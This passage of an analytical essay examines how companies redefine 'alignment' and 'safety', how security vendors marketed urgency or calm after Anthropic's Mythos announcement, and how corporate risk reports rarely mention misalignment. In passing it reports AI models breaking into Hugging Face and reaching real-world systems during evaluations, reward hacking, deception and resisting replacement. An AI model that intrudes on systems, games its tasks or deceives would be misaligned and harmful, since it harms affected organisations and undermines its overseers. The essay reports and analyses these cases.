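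The consultancy Deloitte comes closer to the original concern. In an article for banks, Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues warn of "runaway agents" that bypass limits and may conceal what they are doing. They also list "misaligned goals", giving the example of an agent that denies too many claims to resolve customers' cases quickly. They include unintended goals, but attribute them to ambiguous prompts, incomplete instructions and faulty memory updates rather than to how a developer trained the model. The consequences they describe are also on the scale of a bank's operations, such as delayed payments. In their endnotes, they cite a METR post about AI agents that copy themselves beyond human control as support for a point about data leaking through unsecured connections.

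### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting a general improvement in a model's capabilities as progress on safety. For example, a company might train a larger model that knows more facts, find that it scores higher on a truthfulness test, and announce that the model is safer. This is a different problem from using a narrow definition of safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how easily this could happen. They gave 26 chat models ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. They then combined each model's results into a single capability score, using the combination that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative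 correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer, a common test of alignment | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
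| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench was therefore about as good a measure of general ability as tests designed for that purpose. A company whose "alignment" score has gone up may only have built a smarter model. The improvement still has some value, since a model that makes fewer mistakes can do less accidental harm, but readers can't tell from the score whether the company did any safety work that it wouldn't have done anyway.

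The study also reports the argument that alignment has shrunk to "business alignment", meaning better summaries, code and copy editing. Ren and colleagues list this among intuitive arguments they consider unreliable, so it is not one of their findings. Several of them, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before. The study's criticism of safety research therefore came from people who took catastrophic risk seriously.

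The models in that study are long out of date, and its figures may not hold for current models or tests. The later *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined a developer's vocabulary instead, counting words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. OpenAI used "alignment" 57 times and "safe" or related words 64 times in 2022, compared with 40 and 687 times in 2024. It also changed the label on a 2023 article, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". The counts show that a frontier developer, and not only downstream companies, was moving towards the broader term, but they don't show what OpenAI meant by either word or that it was exaggerating its progress.

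### Why no group owns these words

Companies can fairly reply that AI researchers didn't invent the word "alignment". *The AI advantage starts with alignment*, written for the consultancy PwC by Atkinson, Brown and colleagues (2026), uses it to mean that executives, investors and employees agree on a company's plans for AI. This is an ordinary management term, and few readers would mistake it for a claim about how models behave. *Why Enterprise AI Fails*, from the smaller consultancy Robots & Pencils, is more confusing because it applies the researchers' phrase "the alignment problem" to leaders who disagree about business outcomes.

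"Safety" has an older technical meaning too. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites an international standard that defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". On this view, a society first decides how much risk it will accept from a particular use of a technology, and engineers must then show that a system stays within that limit. At the strictest of four standard levels, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

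Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the AI labs of "safety revisionism", or borrowing the terms of safety engineering without its requirements. A traditional safety case, for instance, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. They say the labs apply the term to general claims, such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or giving a numerical limit. They also object to treating alignment as safety, because a system can be dangerous while doing exactly what its designers intended. This is a strong point, and it applies to vendors too. A toxicity filter doesn't make a product safe in the engineering sense unless someone has specified what the product is for and how often the filter may fail.

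The numerical approach is harder to apply to loss of control, the danger in the warnings. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by testing many valves, but they can't estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system that way. Khlaaf and Myers West regard such dangers as speculative and would keep them out of safety assessments. Someone who thinks them plausible could reply that a risk may be intolerable even if it is hard to measure.

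Philosophers also disagree about how much the field of AI safety should include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it should cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. They think many researchers accept this definition when asked but in practice reserve the term for catastrophes caused by future systems. They defend the broad definition partly on practical grounds, arguing that it would let people judge each project by how much harm it might prevent and would bring experts on social harms into policy discussions.

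By this definition, the many companies that call work on bias "AI safety" are using the term correctly. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to cover present harms as well as catastrophic ones. IBM's *What is AI safety?* fits their view fairly well, because it covers bias and privacy but also has a section on loss of control and quotes the extinction statement in full. A definition that covers only content filtering is too narrow even by the broadest account of the field.

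A company can also choose a narrow meaning and say so. The AI Alliance, an industry group, writes in a guide that safety "can be defined to mean many things" and that the guide will focus on known harms such as hate speech and leaks of proprietary data. Readers won't learn much about loss of control from the guide, but they have no reason to think it covers that subject.

TDWI's *What Is AI Safety* (2026), written for people who work with data, is less clear about what it leaves out. It says that people often picture science-fiction scenarios, but that everyday safety work is "considerably more grounded" and concerns whether systems do what they are supposed to do. This describes much of the work reasonably well, and TDWI also mentions alignment. But everyday work can include testing whether a model will resist being replaced, so the contrast may lead readers to think that the practical researchers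 and the worried ones are different people.

### A test for definitions

Nobody can settle the correct meaning of these words, so it is more useful to ask whether a company's definition lets a reader identify the danger described in the original warning. One way to check is to substitute the definition into the warning. In August 2026, OpenAI called its models' actions at Hugging Face misaligned and described the incident as a warning shot about loss of control. The table shows how a reader would understand "misaligned" in that statement using company definitions.

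| Definition | What the reader would learn about the models | Could the reader state the fear? |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | They broke company policy or used the wrong tone | No |
| Forrester, "align by design" | They missed business goals or ignored company standards | No |
| Jonker and Gomstyn, opening definition | They were not helpful, safe or reliable enough | Barely |
| Jonker and Gomstyn, full article | They looked for a way to score without doing the task, and such systems might escape control | Yes |
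| Goss and colleagues | They misread their instructions or got around their limits | Mostly |

Fin's version is true, because breaking into another company's network violates company policy. But the same sentence would also be true of a chatbot that was rude to a customer, so readers can't tell from it why OpenAI was alarmed.

A company can pass this test without agreeing with the warning. Jonker and Gomstyn concede that the threat to all life may sound "far-fetched", but their readers can still say what the threat is. The test doesn't apply to PwC's article, which isn't about the behaviour of AI.

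A company can explain what worries alignment researchers in a short passage. TechTarget's *AI alignment* separates the goals people intend, the goals they specify and the goals a system actually pursues, which is enough to explain how the three can differ. Credo AI's *AI Alignment* explains the concern in one sentence, defining alignment as ensuring that systems pursue goals reflecting human values "rather than optimizing the instructions or proxies used during training". It turns to compliance and operational risk only after telling customers about this concern.

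## Commercial positioning: selling remedies, urgency or calm

Commercial positioning means using a warning, or doubt about a warning, to help sell a product or service. A company can repeat a warning to attract customers, or it can accuse competitors of frightening people and present itself as the sensible choice. Companies taking either approach may be right about the risk. Companies did both in 2026 after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and others turned the news into a schedule of work for their clients.

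### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, but the announcement was about hacking. Anthropic wrote that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, its researchers had used the model to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

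Anthropic described three of the model's findings. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. The maintainers had already fixed the flaws in all three. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once Anthropic releases them, anyone can check that it had them in April.

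Anthropic warned that people could use AI to carry out more frequent and more destructive cyberattacks. It expected AI's hacking abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, but argued that the same abilities would help defenders. Through Project Glasswing, it therefore gave access to its model to 11 launch partners, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It asked developers, software companies, researchers and governments to work on the problem together, and suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

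Anthropic was also selling a product. It promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. On the day of the announcement, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) presented the model to Amazon's cloud customers as a way for security teams to speed up defensive work.

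### Investors expected security firms to lose

The first commercial reaction was a fall in security companies' shares, which began before the announcement. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 5% on 27 March, after an unsecured data store had exposed details of the model (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*). Both fell again on 9 April. According to Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026), investors worried that AI was overtaking traditional software companies in general, and one broker downgraded the security firm Zscaler over concerns about demand and competition. Zscaler closed down 11.4%, CrowdStrike 7.5%, SentinelOne 5.4% and Palo Alto Networks 3.9%, while the wider market rose, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

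Then investors changed their minds. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each gained more than 70% between April and the end of May, and *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector* credited the model with renewing enthusiasm for the sector. The facts about Mythos hadn't changed much in those weeks, but investors interpreted them differently. Customers may need fewer security products if an AI model can find flaws cheaply, but they may need more if attackers can use one too. The investment bank Stephens had already suggested the second, more profitable interpretation in March.

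Security companies had two reasons to stress the danger from Mythos. Doing so could persuade customers to buy, and it could reassure shareholders that AI would not replace the companies.

### Selling urgency

Executives use quarterly earnings calls to explain their results to financial analysts, so commercial remarks are to be expected. The calls are still useful evidence, because executives say more openly there than they would in a blog post how a warning helps their business.

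Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave* collected executives' remarks from mid-2026 and suggested that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, might be the best marketer security software has ever had. The table summarises the remarks.

| Company | What it sells | What its executive said |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Firewalls and a broad security platform | Chief executives who had ignored security for years now want to discuss it, and there is a short window to fix old weaknesses |
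| CrowdStrike | Falcon, a platform that monitors computers, identities and AI tools | The world now understands that AI adoption requires security, and AI agents are the newest adversary |
| Cisco | Network equipment | Customers are looking for equipment too old to patch, which will drive a long "super cycle" |
| Rubrik | Data protection and recovery | AI creates risks as fast as it creates productivity, and tools that respond at human speed can't keep up |
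| SentinelOne | Security software | Mythos helps the business, but customers will take years to modernise |
| Elastic | Search and security analytics | Defenders must assume that attackers have such models, and move faster |

Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks was the most candid, saying he had tried for eight years to interest chief executives in cybersecurity and failed, "but Dario did a phenomenal job by having Mythos". By the company's earnings call on 1 September (Palo Alto Networks, *Q4 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026), he was also telling analysts that open models, which anyone can download, could compete with Mythos. This strengthened the case for urgency, since Anthropic can't restrict access to somebody else's model.

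George Kurtz of CrowdStrike mentioned Mythos 11 times on the company's August call, by Constellation Research's count. In the written results, CrowdStrike (2026) quoted him saying that "the Mythos moment" had brought mass-market acceptance that AI adoption needs security, "and that's CrowdStrike". In the summer quarter, the company added $333 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions), 51% more than in the same quarter a year earlier.

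Kurtz told analysts that the growth since Mythos was real revenue and not just meetings, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era*. He also said that QuiltWorks, a programme CrowdStrike launched in April to sell protection against AI-discovered flaws through partner firms, had a pipeline of nearly $400 million. A pipeline is a list of deals a company hopes to close, so the figure measures interest rather than completed sales.

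The revenue figures are solid, but it is less clear how much of the growth Mythos caused. Kurtz gave much of the credit to Falcon Flex, a subscription that makes it easier to buy several CrowdStrike products together, and all ten of the quarter's largest deals used it. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face a few weeks before the call, which would have frightened some customers whatever Anthropic had said. The next quarter set another record, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributed to customers consolidating their purchases through Flex. On the day it reported those results, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, whose shares had fallen furthest among the security firms in April.

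Anthropic had said that a new kind of AI was dangerous enough to withhold. Kurtz told analysts that customers wanted to deploy more AI and that worries about security, compliance and privacy were holding them back. He presented the danger as an obstacle to buying AI, and his remedy was to buy Falcon and then adopt AI faster. That may be good advice for a company that has decided to use AI anyway, but it turns a reason for caution into a reason to go ahead. It also leaves out Anthropic's requests for shared work and perhaps an independent body.

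### Selling calm

Some security firms instead attacked the warnings. The best-developed attack came from Craig Jones, chief security officer of Ontinue. In a post on the company's site, *The Scariest Thing About Anthropic Is How Well they make Fear Resonate*, he accused Anthropic of "heart-attack marketing", his name for a sales pitch that gets darker with every slide until the product appears. Jones also wrote a similar article, *Decoding Anthropic’s Era of Fear Marketing*, in the Disaster Recovery Journal, a trade publication for people who plan for disasters, so the two pieces represent one person's view.

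Jones makes a specific version of the claim that the labs' warnings are marketing. Anthropic publishes safety documents with its models that discuss whether a model gives attackers "uplift", meaning help to do something they couldn't have done alone. Jones says a buyer who reads this concludes that a model dangerous enough to need such tests must be very capable, and isn't alarmed. He adds that Anthropic sets the tests, runs them and reports the results, and that an incentive to look serious about safety is different from an incentive to find problems.

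Jones is most useful on numbers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had credited Mythos with identifying 271 vulnerabilities in one version. Jones cites a researcher who went through the public records and couldn't match the 271 to a clean list of Firefox flaws, partly because the official categories also covered other Mozilla products and partly because "vulnerability", "bug" and "fix" are different units. Some bugs only crash a program while others let an attacker take over a computer, and a single total doesn't show the difference. Jones also notes that people repeated a cost of "under $20,000" as though it were the cost of finding one devastating bug, when it covered about a thousand runs and several dozen findings. He was right to point this out, because the figure was misleading without that context, just as Claude's blackmail rate was misleading when people repeated it without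 its conditions.

He is less convincing elsewhere. He wrote that Anthropic publishes its worries and "then the model ships anyway", which is a poor description of a model that Anthropic had declined to release generally. He complained that outsiders rarely check Anthropic's evaluations, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested Mythos and published its results. He also argued that state hackers don't need Claude because they run their own models. Some surely do, but a British government assessment in November found that attackers were getting access to AI models through illegal resellers as well as using cheap open models, which suggests that commercial models have some value to them.

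Jones also conceded that attackers are using AI, that the threat is growing, and that Mythos has real value for defence. He complained that Anthropic selects and frames true risks to suit itself.

Ontinue sells a service, advertised as AI-powered, that monitors customers' systems and responds to attacks. A calm message about Mythos promotes that service less directly than an alarming one promotes Falcon, but it may help persuade customers to trust the company's judgement. A security chief who is tired of frightening presentations might well prefer a supplier that shares that frustration.

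Integrity360, another security services firm, combined calm and urgency in one post. Its chief technology officer, Richard Ford, pointed out that Anthropic had reported its own results with little outside verification, asked whether this was marketing hype, and judged Mythos capable but not necessarily better than existing models. The post added that in some of Anthropic's tests the researchers had removed the model's guardrails and spent heavily on computing. Those conditions matter for predicting what an ordinary customer's version of the model would do, but they matter less for predicting what a determined attacker could do with a similar model without guardrails.

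At the end of the same post, Ford says that organisations "not building an AI-driven cyber defence" will fall behind and become targets for attackers, and the post then invites readers to get in touch. Integrity360 says the need for control is the same whether or not the claims about Mythos are overstated. This is a weakness in the advice, because the discussion of Mythos gives customers no reason to buy if the company would recommend the same purchase whether Mythos was a breakthrough or a publicity stunt.

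### Selling a work plan

Mathias Fuchs of InfoGuard, a security firm that responds to attacks for European companies, tried to avoid both the urgent tone and the calm one. In *Anthropic's "Claude Mythos"*, Fuchs (2026) called the model neither a revolution nor "PR theater". His post appeared two weeks after the announcement and is the most thorough of these retellings.

He reported evidence on both sides. AISI found that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, but against almost no defences. AISLE, a firm that itself uses AI to look for flaws, gave the flaws Anthropic had published to eight small open models. All eight found the FreeBSD operating system flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and one model cost about $0.11 per million tokens, less than a two-hundredth of Anthropic's planned price for Mythos input. AISLE's result shows that part of the ability was already cheap,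 but probably not that the small models were as good as Mythos, since it is easier to recognise a flaw somebody has already found than to find it in a whole operating system.

Fuchs concluded that the main change would come from mediocre attackers getting better, not from elite ones, and set out what a client should do about it:

- **First 90 days:** assume in planning that attackers have AI, rehearse an attack on an old system, list every system more than ten years old and send new questions to the 20 most important suppliers.
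- **Months 3 to 6:** prepare ways to block an attack before the supplier's fix arrives, keep an inventory of the components inside each piece of software, and try AI for sorting security alerts, with regular checks that its behaviour hasn't drifted.
- **Months 6 to 12:** revise estimates of how quickly attackers exploit a flaw, score suppliers again and search old systems for intruders.

InfoGuard sells some of this. The post links to its threat-modelling and threat-hunting services, and Fuchs mentioned the crisis simulations it runs. But he also gave advice that could lose a security firm money. He told readers not to rebuild their processes in a panic, and warned that vendors would soon offer "Mythos-proof" products, a label with no technical meaning. He also cited an observation by Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, that security vendors and the security chiefs who buy from them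 both have reason to exaggerate such news, because it justifies their budgets.

### A test for commercial bias

As with the labs' own warnings, an adviser's commercial interest doesn't show that the advice is wrong. Ignoring everyone who has such an interest would also leave very few people to listen to, because nearly everyone with detailed knowledge of cyberattacks works in security. Two questions keep the interest apart from the error:

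1. Does the advice coincide with the product?
2. Does independent evidence support the advice?

When a company recommends what it sells, a customer needs independent evidence before acting on the advice. If that evidence exists, the advice is as good as it would be from a disinterested source. Otherwise, the advice may still be correct, but the customer has only the seller's word for it. Advice that goes against the seller's interest earns some initial trust, though an honest adviser can also be mistaken.

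The second question should be whether the evidence supports the whole recommendation. Evidence that cyberattacks are increasing supports doing something about them, but not buying a particular platform.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, provides the best independent check on the Mythos advice. It sells no security software, although its job gives it a reason to urge organisations to take security seriously. On 24 November 2026 it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, built for testing defences, with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The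 officials wrote that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen.

Martin (2026) explains more fully, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, why the attacks were still a problem. The tools work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

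The table applies both questions.

| Advice | Does it coincide with the product? | Does the NCSC's evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco: deal with equipment too old to patch | Yes | Yes, although replacing it is only one option |
| Palo Alto Networks: fix old weaknesses soon, on one platform | Yes | Yes for the weaknesses, no for the single platform |
| Rubrik: replace tools that respond at human speed | Yes | Partly: attacks are faster, but automated defence is immature |
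| CrowdStrike: protect AI adoption with Falcon | Yes | Only the general need for protection |
| Integrity360: build an AI-driven defence | Yes | Weakly |
| Integrity360: keep up with updates, access controls and logging | Partly | Yes |
| Jones: worry about ordinary criminals more than elite hackers | Loosely | Mostly |
| Fuchs: find old systems and close gaps faster | Partly | Yes |
| Fuchs: don't buy "Mythos-proof" products | No | Yes, indirectly |

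Chuck Robbins, Cisco's chief executive, plainly hoped to sell new equipment, but that commercial interest doesn't make his warning wrong. Once a maker stops supporting a device, any flaws found in it stay unfixed, and AI makes those flaws quicker to find. The NCSC made the same diagnosis in *Cyber chief*, blaming "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calling for urgent investment. A customer could have good reasons to follow Robbins's advice, but she could also switch off a device she no longer needs or take it off the internet, which would earn Cisco nothing.

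The advice to fight AI with AI has weaker support. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He did not think autonomous defences were mature enough to rely on. An attacker's agent can usually try again after a mistake, but a mistake by a defender's agent might shut down a hospital's network. AI can still help defenders, and Hugging Face relied on it to investigate its own break-in. But Ford's claim that any organisation without an AI-driven defence is on its way to becoming a target goes well beyond the NCSC's evidence.

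Jones accused Anthropic of invoking elite operations, and his own view of the attackers holds up fairly well. The NCSC described familiar attacks carried out more cheaply. But he went too far in the Disaster Recovery Journal when he described Claude as mainly helping people with relevant knowledge work a little faster. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, told a conference about an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw without being told where to look. CrowdStrike benefits from such stories, but the NCSC also concluded that the tools make attackers more capable.

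### What the test can't settle

The NCSC's assessment also has limits. "Nearly everything" refers to attacks the agency has seen, which are less likely to include stealthier ones. The officials gave no count, so "marked" could mean many things. "Good practice" covers more than installing updates. The NCSC also included "zero trust", in which systems check every request, even those from inside the network. Vendors sell many products for zero trust, so a salesperson could quote the NCSC accurately to help sell them.

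Timing also complicates the verdict. When Kurtz told analysts in August that the future he had predicted was now a reality, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but outside observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen one as of 3 November, though the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expected it. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the rise, which gave Kurtz's earlier claim some public support. CrowdStrike may have seen the attacks earlier in its customers' systems, but it would have had a commercial reason to talk about them even if it hadn't.

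In December, Kurtz said that almost half of the cyberattacks CrowdStrike tracks are now AI-assisted and called the threat landscape the worst of his career (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). This is broadly consistent with the NCSC's finding, but the agency gave no proportion to compare it with. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as AI-assisted, which could range from asking a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email to having an agent carry out the whole attack.

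The calm verdicts on Mythos have held up less well than the alarmed ones. In the spring, Ford doubted that Mythos was better than existing models. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise that AISI had built. AISI had not planted a flaw in the exercise for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. This is ordinary security practice done much faster, so the result changes the urgency of the advice more than its content. It supports vendors' warnings that there was little time, but not their claims about particular products.

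### The question neither side asked

Almost all of this argument was about what an attacker could do with Mythos. Anthropic also tests whether its models, including Mythos, pursue goals that nobody gave them. The announcement barely mentioned this testing. It gave no alignment results and referred readers to a separate system card for the model's "safety properties". So Anthropic was the first to narrow the warning, as it had been when it compared misaligned models to insider threats.

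The vendors kept the warning's existing focus on attackers who misuse AI. Jones examined the premise that the main risk is a sophisticated attacker getting hold of Claude and argued about which attackers that meant, but he didn't consider what Claude might do without one. Integrity360 consulted the Mythos system card only for how well the model could hack and under what conditions. Fuchs came a little closer to considering the models themselves as a risk. He warned that AI models used in defence can change their behaviour without notice, but he meant that their alerts would become less accurate, not that the models might act against their owner. Kurtz called AI agents "the market's newest adversary" but treated them much like any other adversary, as something for Falcon to detect.

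The amplifiers and deflators therefore disagreed about the size of one risk, criminal use of AI, and a customer who read both carefully could conclude that it was the only one. But over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, according to Martin's September article. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials. Good security practice would have stopped many of these actions, just as it stops human attackers. But no criminal had directed the models, so a study of what criminals do with AI can't show how often this will happen.

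The omission matters for Anthropic's main safeguard, which was to choose who could use the model. In October it widened access, letting vetted security professionals apply for its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block dangerous requests. Vetting is a sensible defence against malicious users, but it doesn't establish whether a bank that passes can trust the model to search its systems for weaknesses.

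## Omission: which AI risks large companies leave out of their reports

Security vendors have a commercial reason to talk about AI risk, but most large companies sell nothing that depends on it. They still have to tell investors every year what could go wrong with their business, and many also publish AI policies and principles. These texts show which AI risks companies are willing to acknowledge publicly and which they leave out. Researchers have analysed large numbers of these documents in three studies.

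### How the studies counted

Saeri and colleagues covered the widest range of documents. They took the world's 100 most valuable listed companies in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the 900 ranked below them. They collected an annual report from every company, plus any sustainability reports, AI policies or official web pages that discussed AI risk. They then checked each company against their list of 24 risks. In June 2026 they reached 173 of the companies by email and asked them to point out anything missing, and 16 replied.

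*The AI Risk Observatory*, by Bart Jaworski and Andrew Sutton, covers 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK companies, but no other company documents. A language model classified every passage that mentioned AI by whether it described a risk, what kind of risk, and how much detail the company gave.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* draws on more than 30,000 US annual filings (10-Ks). The researchers counted mentions of AI with a keyword search. To find out which risks companies meant, they read the statements of 50 companies: 20 chosen at random, the ten largest technology firms, and 20 that first mentioned AI as a risk in 2024 but did not describe it as part of their business.

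Mentions of AI risk have risen steeply in the UK and the US. The share of UK annual reports that mention one rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The share of US companies that do so rose from 4% in filings for 2020 to 43% in filings for 2024. Thomson Reuters puts AI disclosure among the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at 72% in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Worldwide, larger companies also seem more likely to acknowledge AI risk. Saeri and colleagues found that 32% of the top 100 companies acknowledged none, and estimated the figure for the top 1,000 at 62%, give or take eight percentage points.

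### The risks companies name

The top 100 companies acknowledged discrimination most often (41%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud and scams (29%), loss of privacy (26%) and the devaluation of human creativity (25%). Only 2% acknowledged misalignment.

Those two companies were IBM and Google's parent, Alphabet. Google wrote in a safety framework from May 2024 that protecting against systems "acting adversarially against humans" might require additional components, which suggests the framework didn't yet cover the problem. IBM was more informative, warning in its guide to AI agents that an agent might inappropriately apply its learned goals in a new situation, or use deception to reach a goal.

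Legal risks took up the most space in the US filings, averaging 11 sentences per company on matters such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act. Competitive risks, such as falling behind rivals, averaged eight sentences, and all risks to society together averaged five. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sorted the risks to society into the same 24 categories. They found no mention of dangerous AI capabilities, and their breakdown has no entry for misalignment. However, they could easily have missed a risk that few companies mention. If 2% of companies mention a risk, a random sample of 50 will include none of them more than a third of the time.

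The UK study can't show whether companies mention misalignment, because misalignment isn't one of its ten categories of risk. A passage about it would probably count as an operational or technical risk. When Jaworski and Sutton had the model generate its own labels for 96 passages about risk, none of the resulting themes fell outside the ten categories. Either those passages didn't mention misalignment or the model labeled it as something else.

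Some of the category names also make companies sound more concerned about society than they were. PepsiCo's remark that AI "may increase our cybersecurity risks" is counted under weapons and cyberattacks, a category that also covers biological weapons. Four of the five statements that Saeri and colleagues quote on the devaluation of human creativity are about intellectual property, including one from the chipmaker Qualcomm, which feared losing its own rights. These companies were describing harm to themselves rather than the harm to everyone that the 2023 warnings were about.

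### Comparison with what experts fear

Companies can't list every risk, so it matters whether they pick the serious ones. To judge this, the researchers used their earlier survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which they asked 272 AI experts how much harm each of the 24 risks was likely to cause by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. The experts rated each risk on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. They answered anonymously in three rounds, and between rounds they could read one another's reasons and change their ratings.

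The table compares their answers with what companies acknowledged. The last column covers the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI.

| Risk | Experts' estimate of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | Top 100 companies acknowledging it | General-purpose developers acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 54% | 4% | 4 of 13 |
| Racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety | 53% | 0% | 0 of 13 |
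| False information | 52% | 16% | 6 of 13 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35% | 8 of 13 |
| Concentration of power | 50% | 0% | 0 of 13 |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 26% | 9 of 13 |
| Discrimination | 39% | 41% | 11 of 13 |
| Misalignment | 39% | 2% | 2 of 13 |
| Fraud and scams | 36% | 29% | 6 of 13 |

Saeri and colleagues ranked 23 risks by severity and again by how many of the top 100 companies acknowledged them. They left out the welfare of AI systems because experts had found it hard to rate. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.16, on a scale where 1 means they are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.54 to 0.28, because there are so few risks to compare. Companies might mention severe risks somewhat less often than mild ones, or slightly more often, but the two rankings are very unlikely to match closely.

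The experts ranked misalignment 14th of the 23 risks, just behind discrimination. They considered the two almost equally likely to do severe harm, yet 20 times as many companies acknowledged discrimination as misalignment. Some of the experts' concern about misalignment may be reflected in their ranking of "dangerous capabilities", which they placed first. That category covers mass harm from a very capable system, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or an accident.

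The risks that companies avoided entirely reflect badly on the AI industry. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged that developers might race at the expense of safety or that AI might concentrate power. In the rest of the sample, only the information company Wolters Kluwer acknowledged racing, and it was describing other companies when it wrote in an e-book on responsible AI that "some vendors" might cut corners to stay competitive.

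The experts were pessimistic, giving 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within about five years. The researchers describe such figures as a summary of what the experts believed, not as measured frequencies. The experts were also rating harm to society, whereas a company writing for investors is mostly thinking about harm to itself. The two lists are therefore likely to differ somewhat, even if every company is doing what the law requires.

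### The developers in the sample

Of the 13 general-purpose developers, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. With so few companies, just one more acknowledging misalignment would have raised that figure to 23%. But the gap between 11 and two is too large to be explained by one or two coding mistakes.

The 13 companies include Google, Microsoft and Meta, but also some that most people would not think of as AI labs, such as Apple, the chipmaker AMD and the telephone company China Mobile. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because the researchers sampled only publicly traded companies. OpenAI and Anthropic issued several of the warnings that other companies retold, so the 15% doesn't measure the share of leading labs that admit to the problem.

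Saeri and colleagues also excluded model cards, the documents that developers publish about individual models. They would therefore have counted a developer that discussed misalignment only in its model cards as not acknowledging the risk. This could have affected the result for several of the 11 companies in that group. One of them was Microsoft, whose chief technology officer and chief scientific officer had both signed the extinction statement in 2023.

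### General and specific disclosure

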